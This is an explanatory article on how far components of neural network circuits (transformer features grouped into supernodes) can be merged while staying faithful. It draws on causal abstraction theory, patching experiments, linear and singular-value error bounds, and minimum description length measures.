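# How far neural network circuit components can be merged before the description stops being faithful

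## Circuits, groups of components and what faithfulness means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's outputs by how its internal parts work. Researchers usually do this by identifying a circuit, which is a set of parts and the connections between them that accounts for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the correct singular or plural verb. A circuit in a language model can have hundreds of parts, too many for anyone to follow at once. Researchers therefore merge parts that seem to do the same job into a few named groups, and reason from the grouped version. Merging shortens the description but may make it worse at predicting what the network does.

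### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Successive layers read this vector and add to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the two additions that layer $k$ makes as

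$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k),$$

where $H_k$ holds the stream at all positions after layer $k$. From the final stream the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads, each of which computes a query vector for the current position, and a key and a value for each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head adds to its output. The second addition comes from the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds the result back along a fixed direction. Because every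 part writes by addition, the input to any head or MLP is the sum of what earlier parts wrote, and researchers can follow each contribution separately.

Single neurons make poor units of explanation, since most of them respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The common remedy is to train a second, sparser network and to read its units, called features, in place of the neurons. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream from features. A transcoder reconstructs the output of an MLP from that MLP's input:

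$$\mathrm{TC}_k(H'_k) = W^{\mathrm{dec}}_k\,\phi\!\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_k H'_k + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_k\right) + b^{\mathrm{dec}}_k \approx \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k).$$

The encoder matrix $W^{\mathrm{enc}}$ detects features, the function $\phi$ together with a training penalty keeps nearly all of them at zero on any one token, and the decoder matrix $W^{\mathrm{dec}}$ writes the active ones back. There are far more features than stream dimensions, and many respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of Texas.

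Features belong to the stand-in network, though, which only approximates the original model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder, and the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. The set of active features can also change with the wording. When Ladner and Althoff swapped one content word for a synonym, the twenty most active transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, overlapped with the original twenty by 0.57 on average across layers (shared features divided by all features in either set). Some of that instability may come from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction on 21% of such paraphrases. Either way, features that a researcher groups on one prompt may not all be active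 on a close paraphrase.

A component is the smallest unit of a given circuit. It can be an attention head, a neuron, a learned feature or a piece of a weight matrix, depending on the study.

### Patching, ablation and the faithfulness score

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define a circuit as the smallest subgraph of the model's computation that still reproduces the whole model's behaviour on a task. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and each edge connects one node's output to another node's input. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges at this level of detail.

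A task consists of paired inputs and a metric. For subject–verb agreement the clean input might be "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet". The metric is the margin by which the model prefers "are" to "is". To find out whether some component matters, researchers use activation patching:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store the component's output.
2. Run the model on the clean input and note the metric.
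3. Run the clean input again, overwrite the component's output with the stored value, and let the later layers compute from the altered state.
4. Compare the metric with its value in step 2.

If the preference for "are" collapses, the component was carrying information about whether the subject was singular or plural. Researchers also copy in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, and check whether the behaviour returns. An interchange intervention sets part of a network to the value it would take on another input, and patching of this kind is the standard example. A null result is hard to interpret because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, several redundant circuits may exist, in which case overwriting one of them changes little.

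Ablation is the broader term for removing a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on the corrupted input. Zero is the riskiest choice because a component may never output zero in normal operation, so the replacement can break the model even when the component is unimportant.

To test a whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues run the clean input and corrupt every edge outside the circuit at once. Edges inside the circuit carry whatever their source node computes during that run, which need not equal its clean value, since some of the source's own inputs may be corrupt. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is faithful. The faithfulness score puts a number on this:

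$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the full model gives "are" a logit 4 higher than "is" on the clean input and 2 lower on the corrupted input. When everything outside the circuit is corrupted, "are" leads by 2.8. The score is (2.8 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the corrupted run, and 1 means that it matches the full model on this metric. The score can also exceed 1. If the researcher leaves out a component that works against the right answer, the lead might rise to 4.6 and the score to 1.1. The circuit would then perform better than the full model but describe it less accurately. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a score of at least 0.85.

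The corrupted input largely defines the task. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of sentences in which the model must name the person who receives something. If the corrupted version puts in a random name, the task becomes choosing the right person over a random one, which is different from producing the right name.

The faithfulness score measures whether the circuit contains enough of the network, but not whether the inside of the circuit has been described correctly. Fidelity is a broader measure of how well a description predicts the network's outputs, both on ordinary inputs and when someone intervenes on the parts. A description that groups components can fail to predict the effects of interventions even when the underlying circuit has a faithfulness score close to 1, so the choice of measure matters a good deal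 once components are merged.

### Attribution graphs and supernodes

Most merging by hand takes place on attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in their present form. An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes that stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

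$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the activation of $s$ times the strength of its connection to $t$. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they took on that prompt. This makes the interactions linear, so that the edges into a feature add up to its input. The price is that the graph cannot explain why attention moved information from one position to another.

The best-known example uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a capable model completes with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a version of this prompt through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found many features that respond to Dallas, many connected with Texas, others connected with the word "capital", and others that raise the logit of "Austin". They grouped each set into a supernode named after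 its contents ("Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin"). In their diagram, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", which promotes "say Austin". "Capital" also feeds into "say Austin", through another supernode called "say a capital". The diagram also shows a shortcut from "Dallas" to the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed the groups first, then tested the diagram's predictions on the model itself. When they set the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their usual activation, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas group and switched on California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These tests changed all members of a group at once, so they provide little evidence about whether the members are interchangeable.

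Similar features are common partly because transcoders split concepts more finely than a reader needs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. In another graph, for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this completion, and all three features push the same later nodes in the same direction, so grouping them into one supernode seems reasonable. In general, Ameisen and colleagues want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to have downstream effects of the same sign. They choose members by judgement, and which similarity counts depends on the claim they are making about the prompt.

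Merging features into supernodes also merges the edges between them. Ameisen and colleagues draw one edge from one supernode to another. To get its weight, they add up the input each member of the receiving supernode gets from the sending supernode, then average these sums, giving more weight to members that take more of their input from outside their own supernode. One edge between two supernodes of ten features each can therefore stand for a hundred connections.

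### The size of the problem

An attribution graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B routinely contains between 600 and 5,000 features, according to Birardi and Paulo (2026) in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. Their graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that even a practised reader needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture in a graph, and more time to validate it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a review by researchers from five organisations, counted more than 7,000 graphs that users had generated on the public site Neuronpedia. Each graph describes one prompt, so a general account of a behaviour needs many of them. Several groups have therefore begun to automate the grouping of features.

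Hand-drawn diagrams keep very little of the attribution graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, examined 15 hand-annotated graphs and found on average about 34 features in six or seven groups. At the level of detail they used for the comparison, a graph has roughly 585 features. Most of the reduction therefore comes from leaving features out, and only the step from 34 features to six or seven groups comes from merging.

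### Merging is not pruning

Pruning leaves components or connections out of the description, while merging keeps them but no longer distinguishes between them. The resulting diagrams can look identical. Suppose components A and B respond to "Dallas" and both feed into C, which responds to "Texas" and feeds into D, which raises the logit of "Austin". Pruning B leaves three boxes in a row, for A, C and D. Merging A with B also leaves three boxes in a row, but the first now stands for both A and B.

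Suppose C receives 2 units of input for each unit of activation in A and half a unit for each unit in B. The merged description keeps only the total activation of A and B as its group summary and multiplies it by the average weight of 1.25. Its prediction of C's input therefore differs from the unmerged description's whenever A and B have different activations.

| Input to C | when A = 3, B = 1 | when A = 1, B = 3 |
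|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| B pruned (held at 0) | 6 | 2 |
| A and B merged (total = 4) | 5 | 5 |

Pruning B removes its contribution, which matters little while B is barely active. Merging A and B loses the information about which one was active, so the merged description gives the same prediction for two states that the network treats differently. It still works well while A and B are active in a steady ratio, if its single weight suits that ratio.

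Most published curves of faithfulness against size come from pruning components rather than merging them. Mueller and colleagues compute the faithfulness score for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them. Ameisen and colleagues vary the pruning threshold for an acronym prompt and report completeness, roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the graph accounts for. Completeness falls from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.58 with 27. Birardi and Paulo, by contrast, do merge components. They sort 458 of their 1,182 Dallas features into eight groups, drop the other 724, and report a completeness of 0.83. But that figure depends only on which 458 features they keep, so it would be the same for any number of groups.

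Ameisen and colleagues write that grouping by hand probably loses information, and they leave readers to judge whether their supernodes are sensible. Nobody can hold 1,182 features in mind, but a single box containing all of them would predict nothing about how "Texas" leads to "Austin". How coarse can a grouping between these extremes get before its predictions fail?

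## What a merged group claims and when the claim is exact

A group in a circuit diagram can be either a label or a single variable, and how far merging can go depends on which is meant. If "Texas" is a label for twenty features, each feature keeps its own activation and its own outgoing connections. If "Texas" is a single variable, one number, the group summary, replaces the twenty activations, and every prediction about later parts of the network has to follow from that number. A label loses no information because the members' activations are still available, while a single variable may lose a great deal or nothing, depending on how the rest of the network uses the members.

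### Labels and single variables

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out a mathematical theory for mechanistic interpretability, makes this distinction precise. It uses causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. A neural network is one such model, and a diagram of supernodes is a coarser one. Any grouping that turns the detailed model into the coarse one breaks down into three operations. Marginalization removes some variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Unlike pruning by ablation, it preserves the influence that passes through the removed variables. Variable merge combines several variables into one, whose value is the list of the old values. Value merge then treats some of those lists as the same value.

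Labeling a group merges only its variables. If two members have activations 3 and 1, the group's value is the pair (3, 1). Summarizing the group as a single variable also requires merging values. If the summary is the total, then (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) all become 4. Merging values does no harm when they have the same effects. The paper uses a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Crimson and scarlet can share one value because the bird pecks at both. A simple case where the merge fails is when X is 0 or 1 and Y equals X + 2. If both values of X become "true", the coarse model doesn't determine whether Y is 2 or 3.

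Researchers who group features do not always state which claim they intend. *ADAG* (2026), a method for grouping features automatically, assigns every feature to exactly one supernode. This partition by itself only labels the features. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion models (a common type of image generator), starts with raw graphs that have a separate node for each feature at each image position, typically around ten thousand nodes. It then merges each feature's nodes into one and sums their attributions to the target feature. The sum is exact for that image and target, but it does not determine what the target would receive if the same activation were at other positions. *DifFRACT* also records each feature's activation at each position, so the individual members can still be recovered.

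### Why patching a whole group does not test its summary

A group is usually checked by patching all its members at once, each with the value it had on another prompt, as in the swap of Texas for California features. In the earlier example of A and B feeding into C, patching in A = 3 and B = 1 gives C an input of 6.5, while patching in A = 1 and B = 3 gives it 3.5, even though A and B total 4 both times. Because the network uses each member's own value rather than the total, the patch works equally well whether or not one number could replace A and B. Its success shows that the members together carry the relevant information, which is all that a label requires.

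Testing a summary requires making a prediction from it. One test is to predict C's input from the total alone and compare the prediction with C's input in the patched network. A more direct test is to change the members' values while holding the summary fixed, for instance by replacing (3, 1) with (1, 3). The merged description predicts no change, but C's input falls by 3.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) uses such a procedure. Whenever the coarse model sets a group to a value, the procedure samples one of the detailed states that map to that value and runs the detailed model with it. The random events in the two models do not correspond one to one, so the procedure compares distributions of outcomes rather than single runs. In a language model, many combinations of activations with the right total probably never occur on real text, and the network's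 response to them may be as misleading as its response to zero ablation. It seems safer to find two real prompts on which the group has the same total and swap the members' states between them.

### Constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, defined what it takes for a coarse model to be exactly right. They begin with a warning against replacing variables X, Y and Z with their sum if settings with equal sums lead to different outcomes. Their strictest definition, constructive abstraction, has these parts:

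1. A partition divides the detailed model's variables into groups, with one further cell for variables that the coarse model leaves out.
2. For each group, a map $\tau_i$ turns the joint state of the members into one value of the coarse variable. Together these maps form $\tau$.
3. Each allowed intervention $i$ on the detailed model has a counterpart $\omega(i)$ in the coarse model.
4. Two routes must always lead to the same place. One is to intervene on the detailed model, let it run and translate the outcome. The other is to translate the intervention first and run the coarse model.

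In symbols,

$$\tau\big(M_L(u, i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_U(u), \omega(i)\big),$$

where $M_L$ is the detailed model, $M_H$ the coarse one, $u$ the external conditions (for a network, the input) and $\tau_U$ the map that translates those conditions.

An intervention on the detailed model has a counterpart in the coarse model only if it fixes the values of whole coarse variables and nothing else. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with 99 voters, whom the coarse model divides into three groups of 33, keeping only the number of yes votes in each. Fixing all 33 votes in a group has a counterpart because it sets the group's count, but forcing one voter to say yes does not, because the count can still be anything from 1 to 33. The definition also requires that the detailed model be able to carry out every intervention that the coarse model allows.

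The definition is strict because an earlier one, called exact transformation, lets the modeller choose the interventions and the distribution of inputs. Beckers and Halpern show that two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and all the probability falls on one input. A supernode diagram's match with a model on one prompt, without interventions, is therefore very little evidence that the diagram is faithful.

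Even in a very small network, whether a merge is exact can depend on which interventions are allowed. *Causal Abstraction* describes a network that computes the larger of two positive inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its three neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ and $x_1 + x_2$, and the output is half their sum. The paper marginalizes out the third neuron and merges the other two into a yes-or-no variable for whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$. The coarse model outputs $x_1$ if yes and $x_2$ if no, which is correct on every input. For inputs 3 and 1, the neurons are 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 3. If the two merged neurons are then overwritten with 5 and 0, their values for inputs 7 and 2, the yes-or-no variable stays at "yes" and the coarse model still predicts 3, but the network outputs (5 + 0 + 4) / 2 = 4.5. The paper presents the coarse model as a constructive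 abstraction, but that holds only if nobody intervenes on the merged neurons.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls the underlying requirement the abstract invariance condition. Two detailed states may share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects. In the small network, (2, 0) and (5, 0) share the value "yes" but lead to different outputs. However, the effects need to agree only after the downstream variables have been merged too.

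### When averaging is exact

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced exact transformations and proved a theorem that uses this slack. A sending group has members $W_1, \dots, W_n$. Each of the $m$ members of a receiving group takes a weighted sum of them, plus noise:

$$Z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij} W_j + F_i.$$

The group summaries are the averages $\widehat W$ and $\widehat Z$. Suppose that every column of the matrix $A$ sums to the same number $a$, so that every sending member has the same total effect on the receiving group. Then

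$$\widehat Z = \frac{an}{m}\,\widehat W + \widehat F,$$

where $\widehat F$ is the average noise, and a model with only these two averages is exact. (The original paper prints the coefficient as $a/m$. The algebra gives $an/m$, as in Beckers and Halpern's restatement.) The theorem allows interventions only on all of $W$, all of $Z$ or both. Nobody may set some members of a group and leave the rest alone.

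The members of the sending group need not have the same connections. For example, let $Z_1 = 2W_1$ and $Z_2 = W_1 + 3W_2$, without noise. Both columns of the weight matrix sum to 3, so the average of $Z$ should be 3 times the average of $W$.

| $W_1, W_2$ | $Z_1$ | $Z_2$ | Average of $Z$ | Prediction from the average of $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

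The prediction is right both times, although $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ change a good deal. Those changes don't matter as long as the rest of the network uses only the average of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. If a later component takes its input from $Z_2$ alone, the difference between 6 and 10 matters, and merging $W_1$ with $W_2$ is no longer exact. Whether a merge is exact therefore depends on the whole path from the group to the output.

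### What it means to set a group to a value

Even when a researcher sets every member of a group, many combinations of values give the same summary, and those combinations can have different effects. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of cholesterol research. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that changed it gave contradictory results. The total is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Diets that raise LDL and diets that raise HDL therefore both raise the total but have opposite effects on the heart.

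Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, argue that interventions on averages are ill-defined for this reason. To raise the total of two members by $\Delta$, one can add $\Delta + c$ to one and subtract $c$ from the other, for any $c$. Even the direction of cause and effect can depend on this choice. In their example, $X_1$ determines $Y_1$, while $Y_2$ determines $X_2$. Someone who acts on $X_1$ and $Y_1$ will conclude that the average of the X's influences the average of the Y's, while someone who acts on $X_2$ and $Y_2$ will conclude that the average of the Y's influences the average of the X's.

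Computation in a transformer runs forward through the layers, which rules out such confusion between single components. It can still arise between groups, because a supernode with members in both early and late layers may both send input to another supernode and receive input from it. Xia and Bareinboim exclude these cases by requiring that the groups can be ordered so that influence runs only forward.

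*Lost in Aggregation* (2026), a paper on aggregate treatments in statistics, describes a further ambiguity. Setting an aggregate could mean fixing every member and cutting it off from its usual causes, or fixing only the total and letting the members respond to their causes within that limit. Experiments on supernodes avoid the ambiguity by specifying how to change the members, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they applied a negative multiple to the Dallas features. The result holds for that method but may not hold for other ways of lowering the group's total by the same amount.

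One remedy is to define the group's values by their effects. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), a value of a coarse cause is a class of detailed states that all have the same effect. Setting the coarse cause to a value then means choosing any state in that class, since the choice doesn't change the effect. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, distinguish this from merging states that respond to their causes in the same way. Merging states by how they respond can capture everything about what activates a group and still fail to predict the group's effects.

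Xia and Bareinboim keep the lossy groups but change what an intervention on them means. Setting a group to a value now means drawing at random from the detailed states with that value. In their example, two insurance companies sell two cheap plans. Claims succeed 90% of the time under plan 1 and 10% under plan 2, so if the plans are merged, the effect of "a cheap plan" is ambiguous. The first company sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, and the second does the reverse. If the draw follows each company's sales, cheap plans succeed 74% of the time at the first company and 26% at the second. This makes the coarse model well-defined, but the effect of "cheap" depends on which company sold the plan. In a circuit, a supernode's effect would likewise depend on the prompts that supply the typical mix of member activations.

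### The error for one linear reader

Trained weights will rarely meet any of these conditions exactly. Rubenstein and colleagues suggested that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an accurate but complex one. *Causal Abstraction* defines approximate abstraction, which measures how much the two models disagree over a chosen distribution of interventions (interchange intervention accuracy is a special case). When everything is linear, a few lines of algebra give the size of the disagreement.

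Call a later component that takes input from the group a reader. Let the group have $n$ members with activations $x_i$, and let the reader's weights on them be $w_i$, so that it receives $\sum_i w_i x_i$. A merged description keeps only the mean activation $\bar x$ and the mean weight $\bar w$, and predicts $n \bar w \bar x$. The error is

$$\sum_i w_i x_i - n\bar w\bar x = \sum_i (w_i - \bar w)(x_i - \bar x).$$

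This follows from multiplying out the right-hand side, which gives $\sum_i w_i x_i - \bar x\sum_i w_i - \bar w\sum_i x_i + n\bar w\bar x$, where each of the two middle sums equals $n\bar w\bar x$.

Suppose the weights are (3, 2) and the activations are (2, 1). The reader receives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. The means are 2.5 and 1.5, so the merged description predicts 2 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 7.5. The formula gives the difference as 0.5 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.5.

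The error is zero if all the weights are equal or all the activations are equal. Equal weights are the better guarantee because only the weights stay fixed across prompts. The error can also be zero by chance, when weights and activations both vary across the members but are uncorrelated. Weights with opposite signs are a particular danger because they can bring the mean weight close to zero even when the individual effects are large.

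Part of the error comes from a poor choice of weight. If the activations in the example always stand in the ratio 2 to 1, a weight of 8/3 per unit of total activation gives exactly 8, and it remains exact however strongly the group fires. Only variation in the ratio causes error that a better weight can't remove, and a single linear reader can avoid even that error if the summary is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ instead of the mean. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (2018) contains a similar result for two linked time series. If the summary weights are chosen to suit the affected series, an intervention influences that series only through the summary's value. The drawback is that such a group is little more than another name for the reader's input.

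### Several readers and one number

Most components in a transformer have many readers, and a summary that suits one may not suit the next. Put the weights in a matrix $W$ with one row per reader and one column per member, so that the readers receive $Wx$. A one-number summary is some weighted sum $s = v^\top x$, and the merged description predicts that reader $k$ receives $u_k s$. It therefore replaces $W$ with $W' = uv^\top$, a matrix of rank one. The average squared error over inputs is

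$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx - W'x\rVert^2 = \lVert (W - W')S\rVert_F^2, \qquad SS^\top = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top].$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The matrix $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ holds the second moments of the activations, which are the averages of the products $x_i x_j$. Scaling by $S$ gives more weight to strong or frequent activation patterns.

The best choice of $W'$ comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes $WS$ as a sum of rank-one pieces whose sizes are the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. *Zero Sum SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash et al., 2026) proves that the best rank-$k$ approximation keeps the $k$ largest pieces and leaves an error of $\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2$. *SVD-LLM* (2024) contains an earlier version of the result. Both papers are about compressing the weight matrices of language models, but the same algebra applies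 to a group of components. With $k = 1$, the best one-number summary has an error equal to the sum of the squared singular values after the first.

For example, a group might have two members with uncorrelated activations of mean zero and variance one, and two readers with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The scaled matrix is then $W$ itself, and both its squared singular values are 2. The readers' average squared inputs add up to 4, and any one-number summary loses at least 2, or half. The total $x_1 + x_2$ loses exactly 2, because it predicts the first reader's input perfectly and provides no information about the second's. If the second reader had weights (2, 2) instead, its input would always be twice the first reader's, and the total would lose nothing.

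Merging loses less when the members' activations are correlated. If the correlation is $\rho$, the squared singular values become $2(1+\rho)$ and $2(1-\rho)$, and for positive $\rho$ the lost share is $(1-\rho)/2$, which is 5% at a correlation of 0.9. Members that nearly always fire together can therefore share one number with little loss, even when their readers respond to them quite differently, but only on inputs that preserve the correlation. An intervention that changes one member and not the other breaks the correlation, so the loss may no longer be small.

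Feature activations are rarely negative, so their means are well above zero. The description can account for these means by adding a constant for each reader, in which case covariances replace the second moments. A group can also be summarized by more than one number. In the example above, a two-number summary would be exact, but it wouldn't merge anything because the group has only two members. For a group of fifty features, the singular values show how many numbers would be enough.

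Small errors at the readers do not guarantee small errors at the model's output. Abbasi and colleagues note this about their own reconstruction error and use gradients to estimate how removing each piece would change the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. By that estimate, removing a piece can raise or lower the loss, so a piece's size is an imperfect guide to its importance.

### Where nonlinearity breaks the derivation

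The formulas describe the input each reader receives, but most readers then apply a nonlinear function to it, which can change the error. The earlier reader, for example, receives 8 when the merged description predicts 7.5. If it outputs the amount by which its input exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise, the error in its output depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 5, the error is still 0.5. With a threshold of 10, the error disappears because the output is zero either way. With a threshold of 7.8, the reader outputs 0.2 in the network but zero in the merged description, and this error can carry over to anything that depends on the reader.

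Thresholds also undermine the singular-value result. Small changes in a silent reader's input don't change its output, so its row of $W$ has no effect while it is silent. Different readers are silent on different prompts, so the best summary for one prompt may be a poor one for another.

Attention is nonlinear in another way, because a head multiplies queries by keys. If one member of a group contributes to the query and another to the key, the attention score contains the product of their activations. That product is 3 when the activations are 3 and 1, and 4 when both are 2. The total is 4 in both cases, so no single weight on the total gives the right product for both. The linear formulas still apply to the input each feature receives within an attribution graph, where the attention patterns stay fixed, but not to an experiment on the model itself in which the patterns respond to the change.

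## Measuring description length and merging to reduce it

Merging is only worthwhile if it makes the description shorter. Counting the boxes in a diagram is an unreliable way to measure length, because a box that stands for two unrelated things can take longer to explain than two boxes that each stand for one.

### The minimum description length principle

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for choosing between explanations of data. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* bases it on the idea that any regularity in data can be used to compress the data. A one-line program can print 10,000 bits that repeat 0001, but the shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence.

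Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978, and its simplest version is a two-part code. Among the candidate hypotheses $H$ for data $D$, choose the one that minimizes

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H).$$

The first part is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. The second is the number needed to state the data to someone who knows the hypothesis. Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to points. A straight line takes few bits to state, but the recipient needs large corrections for most of the points. A polynomial that passes through every point needs no corrections, but it has as many coefficients as there are points. The sum is usually smallest for a fairly simple curve with small errors.

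If the hypothesis assigns probabilities, the second part is $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. The first part has no such natural definition. Grünwald warns that one hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another. The shortest programs for the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for a huge dataset, but it could easily exceed the length of a full description of a seven-box diagram. Description lengths are therefore comparable only under the same code.

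Prequential coding avoids the problem by never transmitting the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends it for studying how networks learn during fine-tuning. It is of little help with circuits, because the researcher wants an explicit model to read.

### What to count

For a merged circuit, the hypothesis is the grouped description and the data are the details of the original circuit. The crudest measures of the hypothesis's length are the number of groups and the number of connections between them. Neither includes the bits needed to specify which group each component belongs to. For $n$ components and $m$ groups, this takes $n\log_2 m$ bits, or about 95 bits for a typical hand-annotated graph with 34 features in seven groups.

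Describing a partition takes fewer bits if the recipient already knows the group sizes. *Representative community divisions of networks* (2021) takes the description length to be the logarithm of $n!/\prod_r n_r!$, the number of partitions with group sizes $n_1, n_2, \dots$. For 34 features, this is 82 bits with six groups of five and one of four, but only 30 bits with one group of 28 and six single features. Minimizing partition bits alone therefore favours lopsided groupings, whether or not the large group makes sense.

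Rosvall and Bergstrom, in *An information-theoretic framework for resolving community structure in complex networks*, give a complete code for a network with $n$ nodes and $l$ links:

$$n\log_2 m + \tfrac{1}{2}m(m+1)\log_2 l + H(Z).$$

The first term encodes the assignment of nodes to groups, and the second encodes the number of links within each group and between each pair of groups. Many networks may fit that summary, and $H(Z)$ is the number of bits needed to pick out the right one.

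Rosvall and Bergstrom applied the code to 40 scientific journals from four fields, with 189 citation links. Using two groups instead of four reduces the first two terms from 156 bits to 63, but the total description is still longer because many more networks fit the coarser summary. Three and five groups also give longer totals than four. The best division into four groups placed 39 of the 40 journals in the right field.

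### Why fewer groups can take longer to describe

The same thing happens in a circuit small enough to work out by hand. Components A1, A2 and A3 each connect to readers 1 and 2, while B1, B2 and B3 each connect to readers 3 and 4. A description has to state each component's group, then how many members of each group connect to each reader. If the counts don't determine which members connect, the description has to state that too.

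| Grouping | Partition | Counts | Which members | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six single components | 15.5 | 24 | 0 | 39.5 |
| A1, A2, A3 and B1, B2, B3 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 22 |
| A1, A2, B1 and A3, B2, B3 | 6 | 16 | 12.7 | 34.7 |
| All six together | 0 | 11.2 | 17.3 | 28.5 |

When the As and Bs are in separate groups, either all the members of a group connect to a reader or none do, so the counts are enough to specify the connections. When all six are in one group, three of them connect to each reader. There are 20 ways to choose those three, so specifying them adds 4.3 bits for each reader. The single group therefore needs a longer description than the separate A and B groups, but a shorter one than the two mixed groups.

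Most circuit diagrams leave out the information in the "which members" column. Without it, a single box takes only 11.2 bits to describe and looks like the best choice, but the description no longer specifies which component affects which reader. This omission causes prediction errors. Description lengths can be compared fairly only when the descriptions predict about equally well.

Describing the As together takes less information because they connect to the same readers, even if they don't connect to one another. Rosvall and Bergstrom found this in a network of ties between members of a karate club, where their method put the five best-connected people in one group and everyone else in the other.

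### The words a person needs

Another possible measure is the length of the explanation each group needs, since people read words rather than bits. *ADAG* generates such explanations automatically. It averages the attributions of a supernode's features, and a language model writes candidate descriptions of the average. A second model tries to predict the attribution scores from each description, and the description whose predictions correlate best with the true scores becomes the supernode's label. This correlation measures how well a description fits, but not how many words a good fit requires. Averaging also means that a group of dissimilar features can get a description that fits the average but none of its members.

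In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead fix the description length by asking a language model for an eight-word label for each component. A component that does several unrelated things can't have a longer label, so it will probably get a vaguer one.

### Compositional description length

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, combine most of these costs in one measure. They represent a network $M$ as a diagram $D$ of boxes and wires. Each box $f$ has a concrete function $[\![f]\!]$, such as multiplication by a weight matrix, and an interpretation $I$ translates these functions into human terms. The compositional description length is

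$$L(M, I) = \underbrace{L(D) + \sum_f L([\![f]\!])}_{\text{representation cost}} + \underbrace{L^{\text{int}}(M, I)}_{\text{interpretation cost}}.$$

The representation cost covers the wiring and what each box computes. The interpretation cost is the length of the translation.

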